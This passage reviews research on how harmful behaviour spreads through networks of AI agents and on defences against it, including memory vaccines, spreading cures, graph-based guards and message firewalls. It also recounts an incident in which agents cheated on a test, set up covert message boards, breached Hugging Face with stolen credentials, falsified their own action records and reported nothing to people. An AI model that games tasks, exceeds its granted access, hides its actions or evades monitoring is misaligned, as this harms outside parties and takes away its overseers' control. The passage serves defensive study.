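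Memory vaccines work because an agent trusts its own history, and an attacker can exploit the same trust. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes attackers who write forged reasoning into an agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a memory store that several agents share. When the agent later retrieves this reasoning, it may assume that it has already made a safety check. An operator that uses vaccines therefore needs to control who can write to memory.

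### Reminders during a long interaction

A defence placed at the start of an agent's history may also weaken as the conversation grows. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* tested reminders given during play in three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each game had five rounds, and the players exchanged messages before each decision.

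The researchers tracked a default player whose system prompt told it only that it was a competitive game player and should follow the rules. In some games, its two opponents had the same prompt. In others, one opponent was told to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits. The table shows the percentage-point change in its score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others.

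| Model | Default opponents | One kind and one malicious opponent | Same opponents, prompt repeated | Same opponents, prompt and trait statement repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more manipulative by their own account, and much more so with a malicious opponent. Qwen and gpt-oss did not. Some of the change may be a reasonable response to betrayal. In one game, an opponent promised to cooperate and then defected. When the default player told it not to do so again, it replied "No promises". In that round, the default player defected against that opponent but still cooperated with the third player.

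The trait statements in the last column came from the player's own answers. If the player had agreed with at least 85 per cent of the statements for a trait such as agreeableness, the researchers picked one of them at random, for instance that it is important to treat people with kindness and respect. They repeated it with the system prompt before each of the player's turns. Adding the statements did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 combinations of model and trait. In the prisoner's dilemma, measurements after each round showed that Llama players drifted towards the malicious player when they got only the prompt, and towards the kind one when they also got the statements.

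There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the repeated prompt told the player that it was competitive, so it's not surprising that repeating it made the player less cooperative. Repeating a rule against cheating might work differently. Second, the trait statements came from the questionnaire the researchers used to measure the result. A player that has just read several times that it values kindness will probably say so when asked, whatever it does in the game.

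Frequent reminders also seem necessary. When the researchers added them on only about a quarter of turns, Machiavellianism rose by 26 points in DeepSeek and 39 in Llama, about as much as with no reminders (though these tests used only the prisoner's dilemma). Even with reminders on every turn, the malicious player still had the highest win rate with all four models, from 44 per cent with DeepSeek to 86 per cent with Llama. A firewall agent that keeps its good character in a competitive setting may need protection from agents that exploit it.

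### A cure that travels with the infection

These defences need access to every agent they protect, but *Cowpox* describes a defence that needs access to only a few. It targets the picture attack of Gu and colleagues, in which the malicious picture spreads because it gets the highest search score in an agent's album.

In the main experiments, the defender controls 4 of 128 agents. The defence works as follows:

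1. An infected agent sends the malicious picture to a defended agent, which produces the harmful sentence.
2. A language model checks the defended agent's answer and flags it as harmful.
3. The defended agent makes a "cure", a harmless picture with a higher search score than the malicious one. It can start from either the malicious picture or a harmless one, and adjusts the pixels until the score is high enough.
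4. The defended agent puts the cure in its album in place of the malicious picture and sends it out in later chats.
5. An infected agent that receives the cure now finds it before the malicious picture, so it stops spreading the infection and spreads the cure.

The checking model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a defended agent usually encounters the malicious picture several times and one correct detection is enough to start the cure. In a single check, the model misjudged about 15 per cent of test answers, mostly by missing harmful ones.

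### When the cure wins

*Cowpox* models agents as clean, infected or cured, and uses four probabilities to describe what happens to the agent that answers in a chat.

| Agent asking | Agent answering | Answering agent becomes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Clean | Infected | β |
| Cured | Clean | Cured | δ |
| Cured | Infected | Cured | ε |
| Infected | Cured | Infected | η |

Let s, r and c be the clean, infected and cured shares of the population. Half of the agents answer in each round, so

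change in r = ½ × (βrs + ηrc − εrc)

change in c = ½ × (δcs + εrc − ηrc).

To simplify this, the paper assumes that agents never recover by themselves and that the cure takes hold in clean agents as easily as in infected ones, so δ = ε. The change in c then becomes ½c × [ε(1 − c) − ηr]. The infected share r can't be larger than 1 − c, so the bracket is positive whenever ε is larger than η and some agents are still uncured. The cure therefore spreads to every agent if it converts infected agents faster than the malicious picture converts cured ones. The paper states the condition as "at least as fast", but its proof works only if ε is strictly larger. If the two are equal, infected and cured agents can coexist indefinitely.

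Even a cure that eventually overtakes the infection can spread slowly. With ε = 0.6, a cure that starts in one of 128 agents needs about 18 rounds to reach half of them, even if no cured agent is reinfected. The infection also has a head start, because the defended agents can't make a cure until they have encountered the malicious picture.

The measured curves show the same delay. Across four versions of the attack, the share of agents infected at any one time peaked at 55 to 78 per cent with the defence and 99 to 100 per cent without it. By round 50, the share had fallen to 3 per cent or less with the defence, compared with at least 94 per cent without it. But 84 to 92 per cent of agents had been infected at least once by round 32. With 16 defended agents instead of 4, the peak fell to about 40 per cent. A few entries in the paper's results can't be right, because they show more agents infected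 at one moment than had ever been infected, but the overall pattern is clear.

Ordinary resistance in so few agents would achieve almost nothing. In the simple epidemic model, making 4 of 128 agents immune lowers R only from 1.8 to about 1.74. The cure works because each agent it reaches goes on to treat others, but it is much less useful if the first infection does lasting damage, such as deleting a user's files.

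### Attackers who know about the cure

In a further test, the attacker took a copy of the cure and adjusted it until it had a higher search score and triggered the harmful sentence again. Releasing the new picture in round 65 caused a second outbreak, which peaked much lower than the first, apparently because the cure's score was already hard to beat.

*Cowpox* argues that the defender always has the easier job, because a cure only needs a high search score, while a malicious picture must also produce the harmful sentence. So for any malicious picture, a better-scoring cure should exist. But the defender still has to detect the new picture and make that cure, and every new version gives the attacker another head start. An attacker could also design a picture whose harmful output gets past the checking model, which the test didn't include.

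Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, tested the defence again and found another drawback. In most settings, nearly all agents still caught the infection at some point, and the cure then displaced other pictures. Over 64 rounds, the variety of pictures the agents retrieved was 41 to 60 per cent of normal. This was better than the 27 to 29 per cent in an undefended group, but the agents were still talking about the same few pictures. The original paper also acknowledges this problem.

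Ma and colleagues propose an alternative in which each agent checks itself for infection before it chats. The agent simulates conversations between several characters, and if they all retrieve the same pictures and say similar things, it labels itself infected. It then deletes its newest picture and chat if its behaviour has just changed. Otherwise it splits its album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting until it has narrowed the infection to three pictures or fewer, which it deletes.

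With self-examination, at most 5.5 per cent of agents ever caught the infection. In a separate test, it removed 98 per cent of malicious pictures but also deleted about a fifth of the harmless ones. The comparison with *Cowpox* isn't quite fair, because self-examination has to run on every agent. If the defender controls them all, cleaning each one directly is better than spreading a cure between them. Self-examination might also wrongly flag an agent with a narrow job, because its conversations would be similar even without an infection.

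### From pictures to text

Three features of the picture experiment made a spreading cure unusually easy to build. The defender can calculate the search score and raise it by changing pixels. Each chat uses only one picture, so the cure completely displaces the malicious one. Software also copies the cure just as it copies the infection. The cure worked almost as well in a group that mixed two language models and two search systems, so it does not depend on every agent being identical.

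The closest equivalent in text is a store of documents that agents search. A firewall agent could write a corrected note that matches the same searches as the harmful one and ranks above it. In the repository example, an agent searching for help with a failing test would find F's explanation before B's tip. But text searches usually return several results, so the agent might read both notes and still choose the cheat. Vaid's agents often chose the cheat when they saw both a warning and an accepted cheat. F would do better to delete B's tip if it has permission.

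In direct conversation, one agent can cure another only by persuading it. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, warned agents persuaded infected partners to clean their own files, but conversation has no equivalent of the search score to guarantee this outcome.

### Should a defence spread by itself

*Agent-Native Immune System* proposes making the spread of defences a standard part of agent networks. Its design has six layers, from hardware that proves an agent's identity to a network through which agents share vaccines. The vaccines range from simple rules to small changes in a model's internal workings. Before release, a simulator would check each vaccine against a collection of harmless behaviour and reject it if it blocked more than a few per cent of that behaviour. Each vaccine would carry an expiry date and a signature showing where it came from.

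None of this has been tested as a system. The paper is presented as a conceptual framework and reports no experiments on how well the vaccines work or how many false alarms they cause. Its epidemic model also needs more work, because agents whose vaccine wears off drop out of the equations when they should become susceptible again.

The case for a defence that spreads is strongest on open networks, where agents have many owners and no defender can install a warning in all of them. A spreading cure can reach those agents without a map of the network, and it travels along the same links as the infection. It also takes the defender little effort, since other agents do most of the distribution.

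Those advantages all depend on a channel that lets a stranger change what an agent does, and the infection exploits the same channel. Owners who close it stop the cure as well as the infection, but if they leave it open, an attacker can send a fake cure. According to the proposal for an immune system, agents may receive malicious vaccines from their peers, and vaccines may push attackers to develop stronger attacks. Agents also reword what they pass on, so a careful warning about one attack could turn into a general distrust of other agents, with the loss of cooperation that Peigné and colleagues measured.

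When the defences are text, they can even work against one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned their agents to refuse any idea that comes with a request to pass it on. An agent with that warning should reject a cure that includes the instruction "tell the others", and rightly, because it can't tell a real cure from a fake.

Signatures would help agents detect fake cures, but an agent can check a signature only if its owner has already decided whose signatures to trust. An owner willing to do that could accept warnings directly from the defender, so the warnings would not need to spread between agents. A spreading cure is needed only to reach agents whose owners have not chosen whom to trust, and those agents have no safe way to tell which cures to accept.

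## Trials of guards that detect and cut off infected agents

An operator that controls a whole network can place a guard between its agents to read what they send and block messages or cut links. This doesn't require the agents' consent, so the operator does not have to persuade them to accept a cure. The operator has to see every message, so guards suit a company's own platform better than an open network with many owners.

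### How a graph-based guard works

Many of the guards that researchers have tested since 2025 treat the network as a graph, with agents as points and the links between them as lines. After each round of messages, such a guard works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each agent's message into a vector, a long list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The guard combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours, usually with a graph neural network, a small model that passes information along the links.
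3. It gives each agent a suspicion score.
4. It acts on the agents with the highest scores, by cutting their links, rewriting their messages or replacing them.

Suppose eight agents discuss a question, and three of them are attackers pushing the same wrong answer. Two messages have a similarity of 0.9 if they support the same answer and 0.3 if they don't. An honest agent's average similarity to the other seven is 0.64 and an attacker's is 0.47, so the attackers stand out. If the attackers win over two honest agents before the guard acts, the five agents supporting the wrong answer average 0.64 and the three remaining honest agents average 0.47, so the honest agents stand out instead. A guard that looks for agents unlike the rest therefore has to act while the infected agents are still a minority.

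### Training with and without examples of attacks

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their guard on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers, so that it would not rely only on what was unusual. They tested it on groups of agents running on five models, with the agents linked in chains, trees, stars and random networks. Some attackers argued for wrong answers, while others passed on instructions hidden in a tool's output or repeated false passages planted in their memory. The guard cut the outgoing links of every agent it flagged.

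The researchers measured the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds. In a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, this share rose from 25 to 74 per cent without the guard but only to 29 per cent with it. In a star network of GPT-4o-mini agents facing tool attacks, the guard cut the final share from 40 to 4 per cent. The guard was trained on groups of only eight agents, but it also worked in a group of 80, where it cut the share from 23 to 2 per cent.

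With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the guard made tool attacks more successful in all four types of network. In the star network, their success rate rose from 17 to 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The guard may have cut off agents whose sound replies had been helping the others. This is hard to check because the paper gives no separate rate for honest agents wrongly cut off.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard on normal conversations only, for operators who have no labelled attacks. It adds random noise to some agents' vectors to create artificial outliers, then trains the guard to separate these from the rest. The guard gives a high suspicion score to an agent whose average similarity to the group is low, as in the example with eight agents. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o-mini agents that the attack had affected after three rounds.

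| Network | Wrong answers, no guard | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | Tool attack, no guard | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 48.0 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Tree | 33.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 45.1 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Star | 50.3 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| Random | 42.0 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 5.1 | 17.7 |

Labels helped when the guard had trained on the kind of attack it faced. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on attackers arguing for wrong answers and tested it on false memories, it ranked a random attacker above a random honest agent only 60 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BlindGuard did so 73 to 79 per cent of the time. A guard trained on known attacks may therefore be of little use against a new kind.

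### When the guard cuts off the wrong agent

In the main tests, BlindGuard always flagged exactly three agents, because the researchers knew that there were three attackers. So whenever it missed an attacker, it cut an honest agent's links instead. A real operator would not know how many attackers there were. When the guard used a fixed threshold instead, it did about as well in chains and trees but worse in stars, where false memories affected 16 per cent of agents rather than 9.

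The guard made one of its mistakes in a star network whose agents were asked where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. An attacker at the edge sent its wrong answer to the centre, and the guard flagged the honest central agent and cut its links. This stopped the spread, because the outer agents could communicate only through the centre. It also ended all communication in the group and left the attacker unidentified. Each agent can still answer a quiz question alone, but if the central agent had been handing out tasks, the whole team would have stopped work.

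Miao and colleagues also found that the guard sometimes flagged honest agents for reasoning in an unusual style, and missed attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats. A firewall agent that warns other agents about a popular cheat would be unusual in the same way, so an operator using both would have to stop the guard from cutting off the firewall agent.

In runs without an attack, BlindGuard hardly affected accuracy, which was 88 to 90 per cent on one set of questions with the guard and 90 per cent without it. This probably understates the harm false alarms can do, because all the agents were answering the same question, so the group could lose a few of them and still vote for the right answer. A coding team that loses its only tester has no other agent to do the testing.

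### Attackers and the agents they infect

Cutting off the attackers may not stop the harm if they have already persuaded other agents. *INFA-Guard* reports an experiment that compared dealing with the attackers alone to dealing with both the attackers and the agents they had infected. After three rounds, attack success was 11 percentage points higher for false memories, and 30 points higher for tool attacks, when the defence ignored the infected agents.

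The paper's own guard therefore gives each agent two scores, one for being an original attacker and one for being infected. It also assumes that every infected agent caught the wrong answer from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the guard either clears the agent or flags the most suspicious of its neighbours, depending on how far away the known attackers are and whether the agent's score is rising. This could make the guard flag agents wrongly, because an honest agent can also reach a wrong answer on its own.

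The guard replaces attackers with a copy of the agent it rates most trustworthy, and uses GPT-4o to rewrite the replies of infected agents. It leaves the links between agents in place. The table shows the percentage of agents affected after three rounds in random networks.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
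| Wrong answers, common sense | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Wrong answers, exam questions | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Wrong answers, maths | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| False memories | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every row, but part of its advantage may come from GPT-4o's knowledge. The rewriting prompt included instructions to remove harmful content and to give the correct answer, and GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. The repair might work less well on questions that GPT-4o can't answer. Replacing an agent with a copy of another also works better in a discussion group than in a team with different roles, because the copy keeps the role and memory of the agent it was copied from. The paper does not report how often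 the guard replaced or rewrote honest agents.

Huang and colleagues' "challenger" and "inspector" defences recovered most of the accuracy lost in a coding team, but barely helped the Qwen agents with common-sense questions. They left 73 and 76 per cent of agents affected, compared with 79 per cent with no defence. Perhaps they helped less because common-sense answers are harder to check than code.

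All these trials used planted attackers, so none tested guards against reward hacking that spreads without an attacker. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that evaluations of graph-based guards focus on malicious agents and leave out ordinary failures, such as an agent working from outdated information.

### Checking messages before delivery

A guard that waits until agents have replied before cutting their links cannot undo what they have already done, such as sending a password to an outsider. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each message before its recipient sees it.

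Their guard adds the message to a simplified model of the network and estimates how it would change each agent and the group as a whole. A second model, trained only on normal conversations, then tries to reconstruct the result. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so the guard flags messages that produce a large error. The guard blocks suspicious messages from outside the network. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it deletes the message and has the sender write a new one, so both agents stay in the team.

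Without a guard, 51 per cent of false-memory attacks succeeded, averaged over four types of network. SAIGuard reduced this to 3 per cent, while G-Safeguard and BlindGuard each reduced it to about 40 per cent. In their own tests of BlindGuard, Miao and colleagues had found that it reduced the share of agents affected by such attacks from 18–26 per cent to 7–10 per cent. The two papers measured success differently, but the gap between their BlindGuard results suggests that a guard's results in its designers' tests may not apply in another setting.

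The comparison also favours SAIGuard because it could replace a malicious prompt before the targeted agent acted on it, while the other guards acted only after the attackers had sent messages. Checking early may matter more than the simulation. Without the simulation, the guard's score for detecting false memories fell only from 98.7 to 96.0 per cent. This score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

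### Restricting the form of messages

All these guards have to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* instead restricts what any message can contain. The current version of the paper describes two firewalls around a personal assistant that deals with outside agents, such as a travel company's.

The first firewall controls what information reaches the assistant. Suppose the travel agent writes that a room costs about 145 euros a night from 15 to 18 March, and that the user must book within the hour. A language model turns the message into a form with fixed fields, such as price, dates and star rating. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the form does not allow. It also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", since an attacker could hide instructions in a name. The form has no field for urgency, so the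 demand to book within the hour never reaches the assistant.

The second firewall controls outgoing information by making personal data less specific before the assistant sees it. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines becomes a food allergy if that is all a restaurant booking requires. Outside agents cannot influence this step because the firewall never reads their messages.

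The paper tested both firewalls against 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the firewalls cut the success rate of attacks on privacy from 84 to 10 per cent, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 60 to 3 per cent. The quality of the assistant's work stayed the same or improved.

The incoming firewall treats every message alike, so it doesn't need to identify the attacker. But it can't detect a lie that fits the form, such as a false price. If the attacker's text misleads the language model that fills in the form, a wrong but valid entry would pass the program's checks too.

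A fixed form also has to cover everything agents legitimately need to communicate. The paper accepts that this is impossible for general tasks such as web search, where the model has to read free text. A fixed form would not work for a shared code repository either, because a hard-coded answer is valid code and would pass the check. Even in a suitable task, a firewall agent could not warn the others unless the form had a field for warnings. A sensible compromise would be to use fixed forms for routine messages and a guard that judges the content of the rest.

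### Why most alarms can be false

When infection is rare, even an accurate guard flags mostly healthy agents. Suppose 10 of a network's 1,000 agents are infected, and the guard detects 95 per cent of infected agents but wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones. On average, it flags 9.5 infected agents and 49.5 healthy ones, so only 16 per cent of the agents it cuts off are infected.

This problem is hard to see in the trials because attackers are so common in them. Shi and colleagues normally attacked three agents in a group of eight. With that share of attackers, 92 per cent of the same guard's alarms would be correct. Their own guard's alarms on false memories were correct 98 per cent of the time, and it caught 99 per cent of harmful messages. If three in eight of the messages it checked were harmful, its false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent. At that rate, about half of its alarms would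 be false in a network where only one message in 100 is harmful.

A guard that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy agents also disrupts more than 5 per cent of healthy teams. If the agents work in teams of six, about 26 per cent of healthy teams lose at least one member in a single check. If the guard checks every round and its mistakes are independent, 40 per cent of healthy agents get at least one false alarm within ten rounds.

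A guard can isolate fewer healthy agents by responding in stages. After the first alarm, it could hold an agent's messages while the agent keeps working, and isolate the agent only if a second check agrees. If the second check is independent and equally accurate, it confirms the alarm for about nine infected agents and 2.5 healthy ones. The share of isolated agents that are infected rises from 16 to 78 per cent, but the guard misses one infected agent on average instead of half of one. The second check covers only 59 agents, so it can be slower and more thorough. The guard has to keep the held messages hidden during this check, because Vaid's agents often copied cheats that they could see a reviewer had rejected.

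*PropGuard* (2026) uses a similar two-step process. A model first gathers suspects by following links from agents that already look compromised, with instructions that missing a compromised agent is worse than including a sound one. A separate step then examines each suspect. That priority makes sense for the first step, but in a step that decides which agents to isolate, it would lead to sound agents being cut off. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) instead varies the strength of the guard's correction, from about 30 to 50 per cent for agents just above the alarm threshold to full strength for the most abnormal ones.

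A guard can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. The guard in *DART* (2026) isolates an agent only when the agent's rate of abnormal behaviour over several recent rounds reaches 65 per cent. In a simulation, it isolated all three malicious agents and none of the 19 honest ones. With so few honest agents, the true rate of wrongful isolation could be as high as about 15 per cent. But waiting gives an infection more time to spread. The guard needed 11 rounds to isolate one attacker and 20 to isolate another that misbehaved only some of the time. In some of Vaid's networks, cheating had spread widely within three rounds.

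### Guards that share the agents' weaknesses

A guard that uses a language model to judge content can be misled by the same text that misleads the agents it protects. Similarly, most of the reviewers in Hu and colleagues' study became more lenient when told that tests had passed. Graph-based guards that only compare vectors can't be persuaded this way because they don't follow instructions, but they may miss a harmful message that resembles normal ones. Miao and colleagues tested a simple form of this disguise by having attackers imitate honest reasoning. It didn't make the attack more successful overall, but they expect that more careful imitation could.

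An operator can limit the damage if an attacker manages to manipulate the guard by starting each check with a clean context, so that nobody can influence the guard gradually over many messages, and by allowing it only a few fixed verdicts. The incoming firewall in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* also uses an ordinary program to check the language model's output.

Adding more guards helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent guards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, only 0.1 per cent of attacks will get past all three. If the guards are copies that fail on the same attacks, 10 per cent will still get through. If all three share half of their misses, about 5 per cent will get through, and adding more guards barely changes that.

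If any one guard can isolate an agent, adding guards also produces more false alarms. With three independent guards that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of healthy agents, 14 per cent of healthy agents would lose their links. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to 0.7 per cent but raises the share of missed attacks to 2.8 per cent.

Using a guard from a different model family may help because models with different developers and training data should share fewer weaknesses. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that a single guard model is not enough to protect computing infrastructure, and proposes taking shared failures into account when choosing groups of checkers. The benefit may be modest because different models often make the same mistakes.

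The trials provide little direct evidence on whether a guard works better when it comes from a different model family than the agents it protects. INFA-Guard used GPT-4o to rewrite replies for both the GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen teams. If a different family were a clear advantage, the guard should have helped the Qwen team more. On common-sense questions it did, reducing the share of affected agents by 83 per cent for Qwen and 61 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. For tool attacks, however, the reduction was 74 per cent for Qwen and 97 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The two models also differ in ability and in how easily attackers sway them, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the guard's family.

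A separate guard model may also be too weak to detect many unsafe instructions. *SafePro* (2026) used instructions for professional work to test two small models built to detect unsafe requests. One detected 50.5 per cent of the unsafe instructions and the other 10.9 per cent. The larger models that ran the agents did much better when asked to judge the same kind of instructions. An operator who wants a guard that doesn't share the agents' weaknesses may therefore have to accept a less capable one.

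Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a guard, because a guard's misses matter only when the same attacks work on the agents. Suppose 30 per cent of attacks work on the agents. Guard A runs on the same model as the agents and misses 10 per cent of all attacks, all of which work on the agents, so 10 per cent get through. Guard B misses 20 per cent, but independently of whether they work on the agents, so only 6 per cent get through. An independent guard that misses half of all attacks would let through 15 per cent, which is worse than guard A. To compare guards, an operator could collect attacks that have worked on its agents and count how many each guard misses.

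## Records from deployed agents

In tests, the testers choose which attacks a guard agent faces. Records of agents working on live systems show which harmful behaviours can spread when nobody has staged them, and whether any agent resists unprompted. But these records have no control group, and the organisations involved choose what to publish. Dramatic failures also get more attention than successes, partly because an agent that talks the others out of a break-in may leave no incident to report.

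### How an attack spread among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some were searching the store for ways to cheat when they noticed traces of other agents. On 8 July, one of them used the store to post a request for help, and three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

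Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model.

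For the first two days, most agents on the board pursued other ways to cheat. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and a second repeated the attack and posted its method. Every agent could read every post, so one working example reached hundreds of agents at once. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

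Methods seem to have spread better once an agent had packaged them for others to use. At least three agents found ways to falsify the record of their own actions, but few others adopted them. Another agent then posted ready-to-use code with instructions, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the earlier versions failed to spread. If packaging was the reason, a filter that removed the code would slow the spread of a technique even if the idea got through.

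The board also had hubs. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this hub. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. The attack's eleven main coordinators had all stopped by early that day, and activity fell sharply. The network models predict such a fall when a network loses its hubs. But many ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had produced little of use to those that remained, which could also explain the fall.

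Much of this work continued because the agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They believed this after reading the paper describing ExploitGym. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret answers to their tasks, and they could have submitted them, because OpenAI ran no such check. Instead, they told newcomers about the supposed check and spent days looking for ways around it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

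The agents did correct some other mistakes. When one agent blamed a series of resets on memory errors, others reported resets that didn't fit that explanation, and it lost support. Agents could observe resets while they worked, but an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it had no easy way to tell the others how the scoring had gone.

### Objections, vetoes and reports

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

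That line comes from a single agent, and nobody has measured how common its reasoning was. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. No label covered joining because others already had.

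In the clearest case of one agent stopping another, an agent had found someone's email credentials and considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The second agent acted as a firewall agent here, but it was apparently the same agent that had given the board its first working Hugging Face credentials. The veto worked only because the first agent asked and waited. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

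No agent is known to have alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some posted on the message board instead. An obvious place to send reports might have helped, although these agents did not look for one. Most of the agents also ran on the same model, so a general reluctance to report in that model would have affected nearly all of them.

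These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was assessing. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

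### Why the message board came back

According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another notes in the software store since 12 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the messages. The company also blocked some of the routes the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had built a new message board by a different method.

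Erasing the messages did not remove the agents' tendency to seek help from one another, because part of it was probably in the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model while earlier boards existed, and it later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. The agents also still faced impossible tasks, so even those with no memory of the old board had a reason to seek help.

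On 19 July, agents running on a different model found files that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then went much further than in its previous repair, disabling 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 25 July, it had stopped training and running the unreleased model and its derivatives.

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products, to measure what the models could do. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and was not running on these tests. General security monitoring was on and produced the June alert, so Anderson's claim that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring is only partly right. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging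 Face. That is plausible, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the run continued after the June alert.

Better instructions might have prevented much of the harm. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product. This could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The experiments changed both at once, so they don't show how much each contributed.

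### Whether peers changed the agents

There are two main explanations for the swarm. Peers may have led agents to do things they would otherwise have avoided, or agents already trying to cheat may have found one another. Anderson considers both and notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI's figures support the second explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, perhaps because they had longer to search for a shortcut.

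The best evidence for peer influence is that some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to postpone the experiment. Another urged it to keep its promise because the results could help hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have agreed. It would have had little reason to agree if it cared only about cheating on its own task. In its report, OpenAI also lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident.

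Both explanations could be right. The search for a way to cheat explains which agents found the board, and peer influence may explain much of what they did there. The board also supplied credentials and working methods that most agents would not have found alone. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated tasks assigned by other agents as legitimate instructions.

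Nobody can tell from the record how many of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. Agents that never found the board are a poor comparison group, because they probably had easier tasks or less time. A fair test would give all agents the same impossible tasks and budget, but let only a random half reach a board. Vaid's experiments randomised what agents saw and found that seeing a peer's cheat changes an agent's behaviour, but in a much simpler setting.

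The answer affects which defence to choose. If the agents were already set on cheating, removing impossible tasks and closing shared channels would do more than a firewall agent that argued against the attack. If their peers led them to cheat, an early warning on the board could have kept many of them from joining in.

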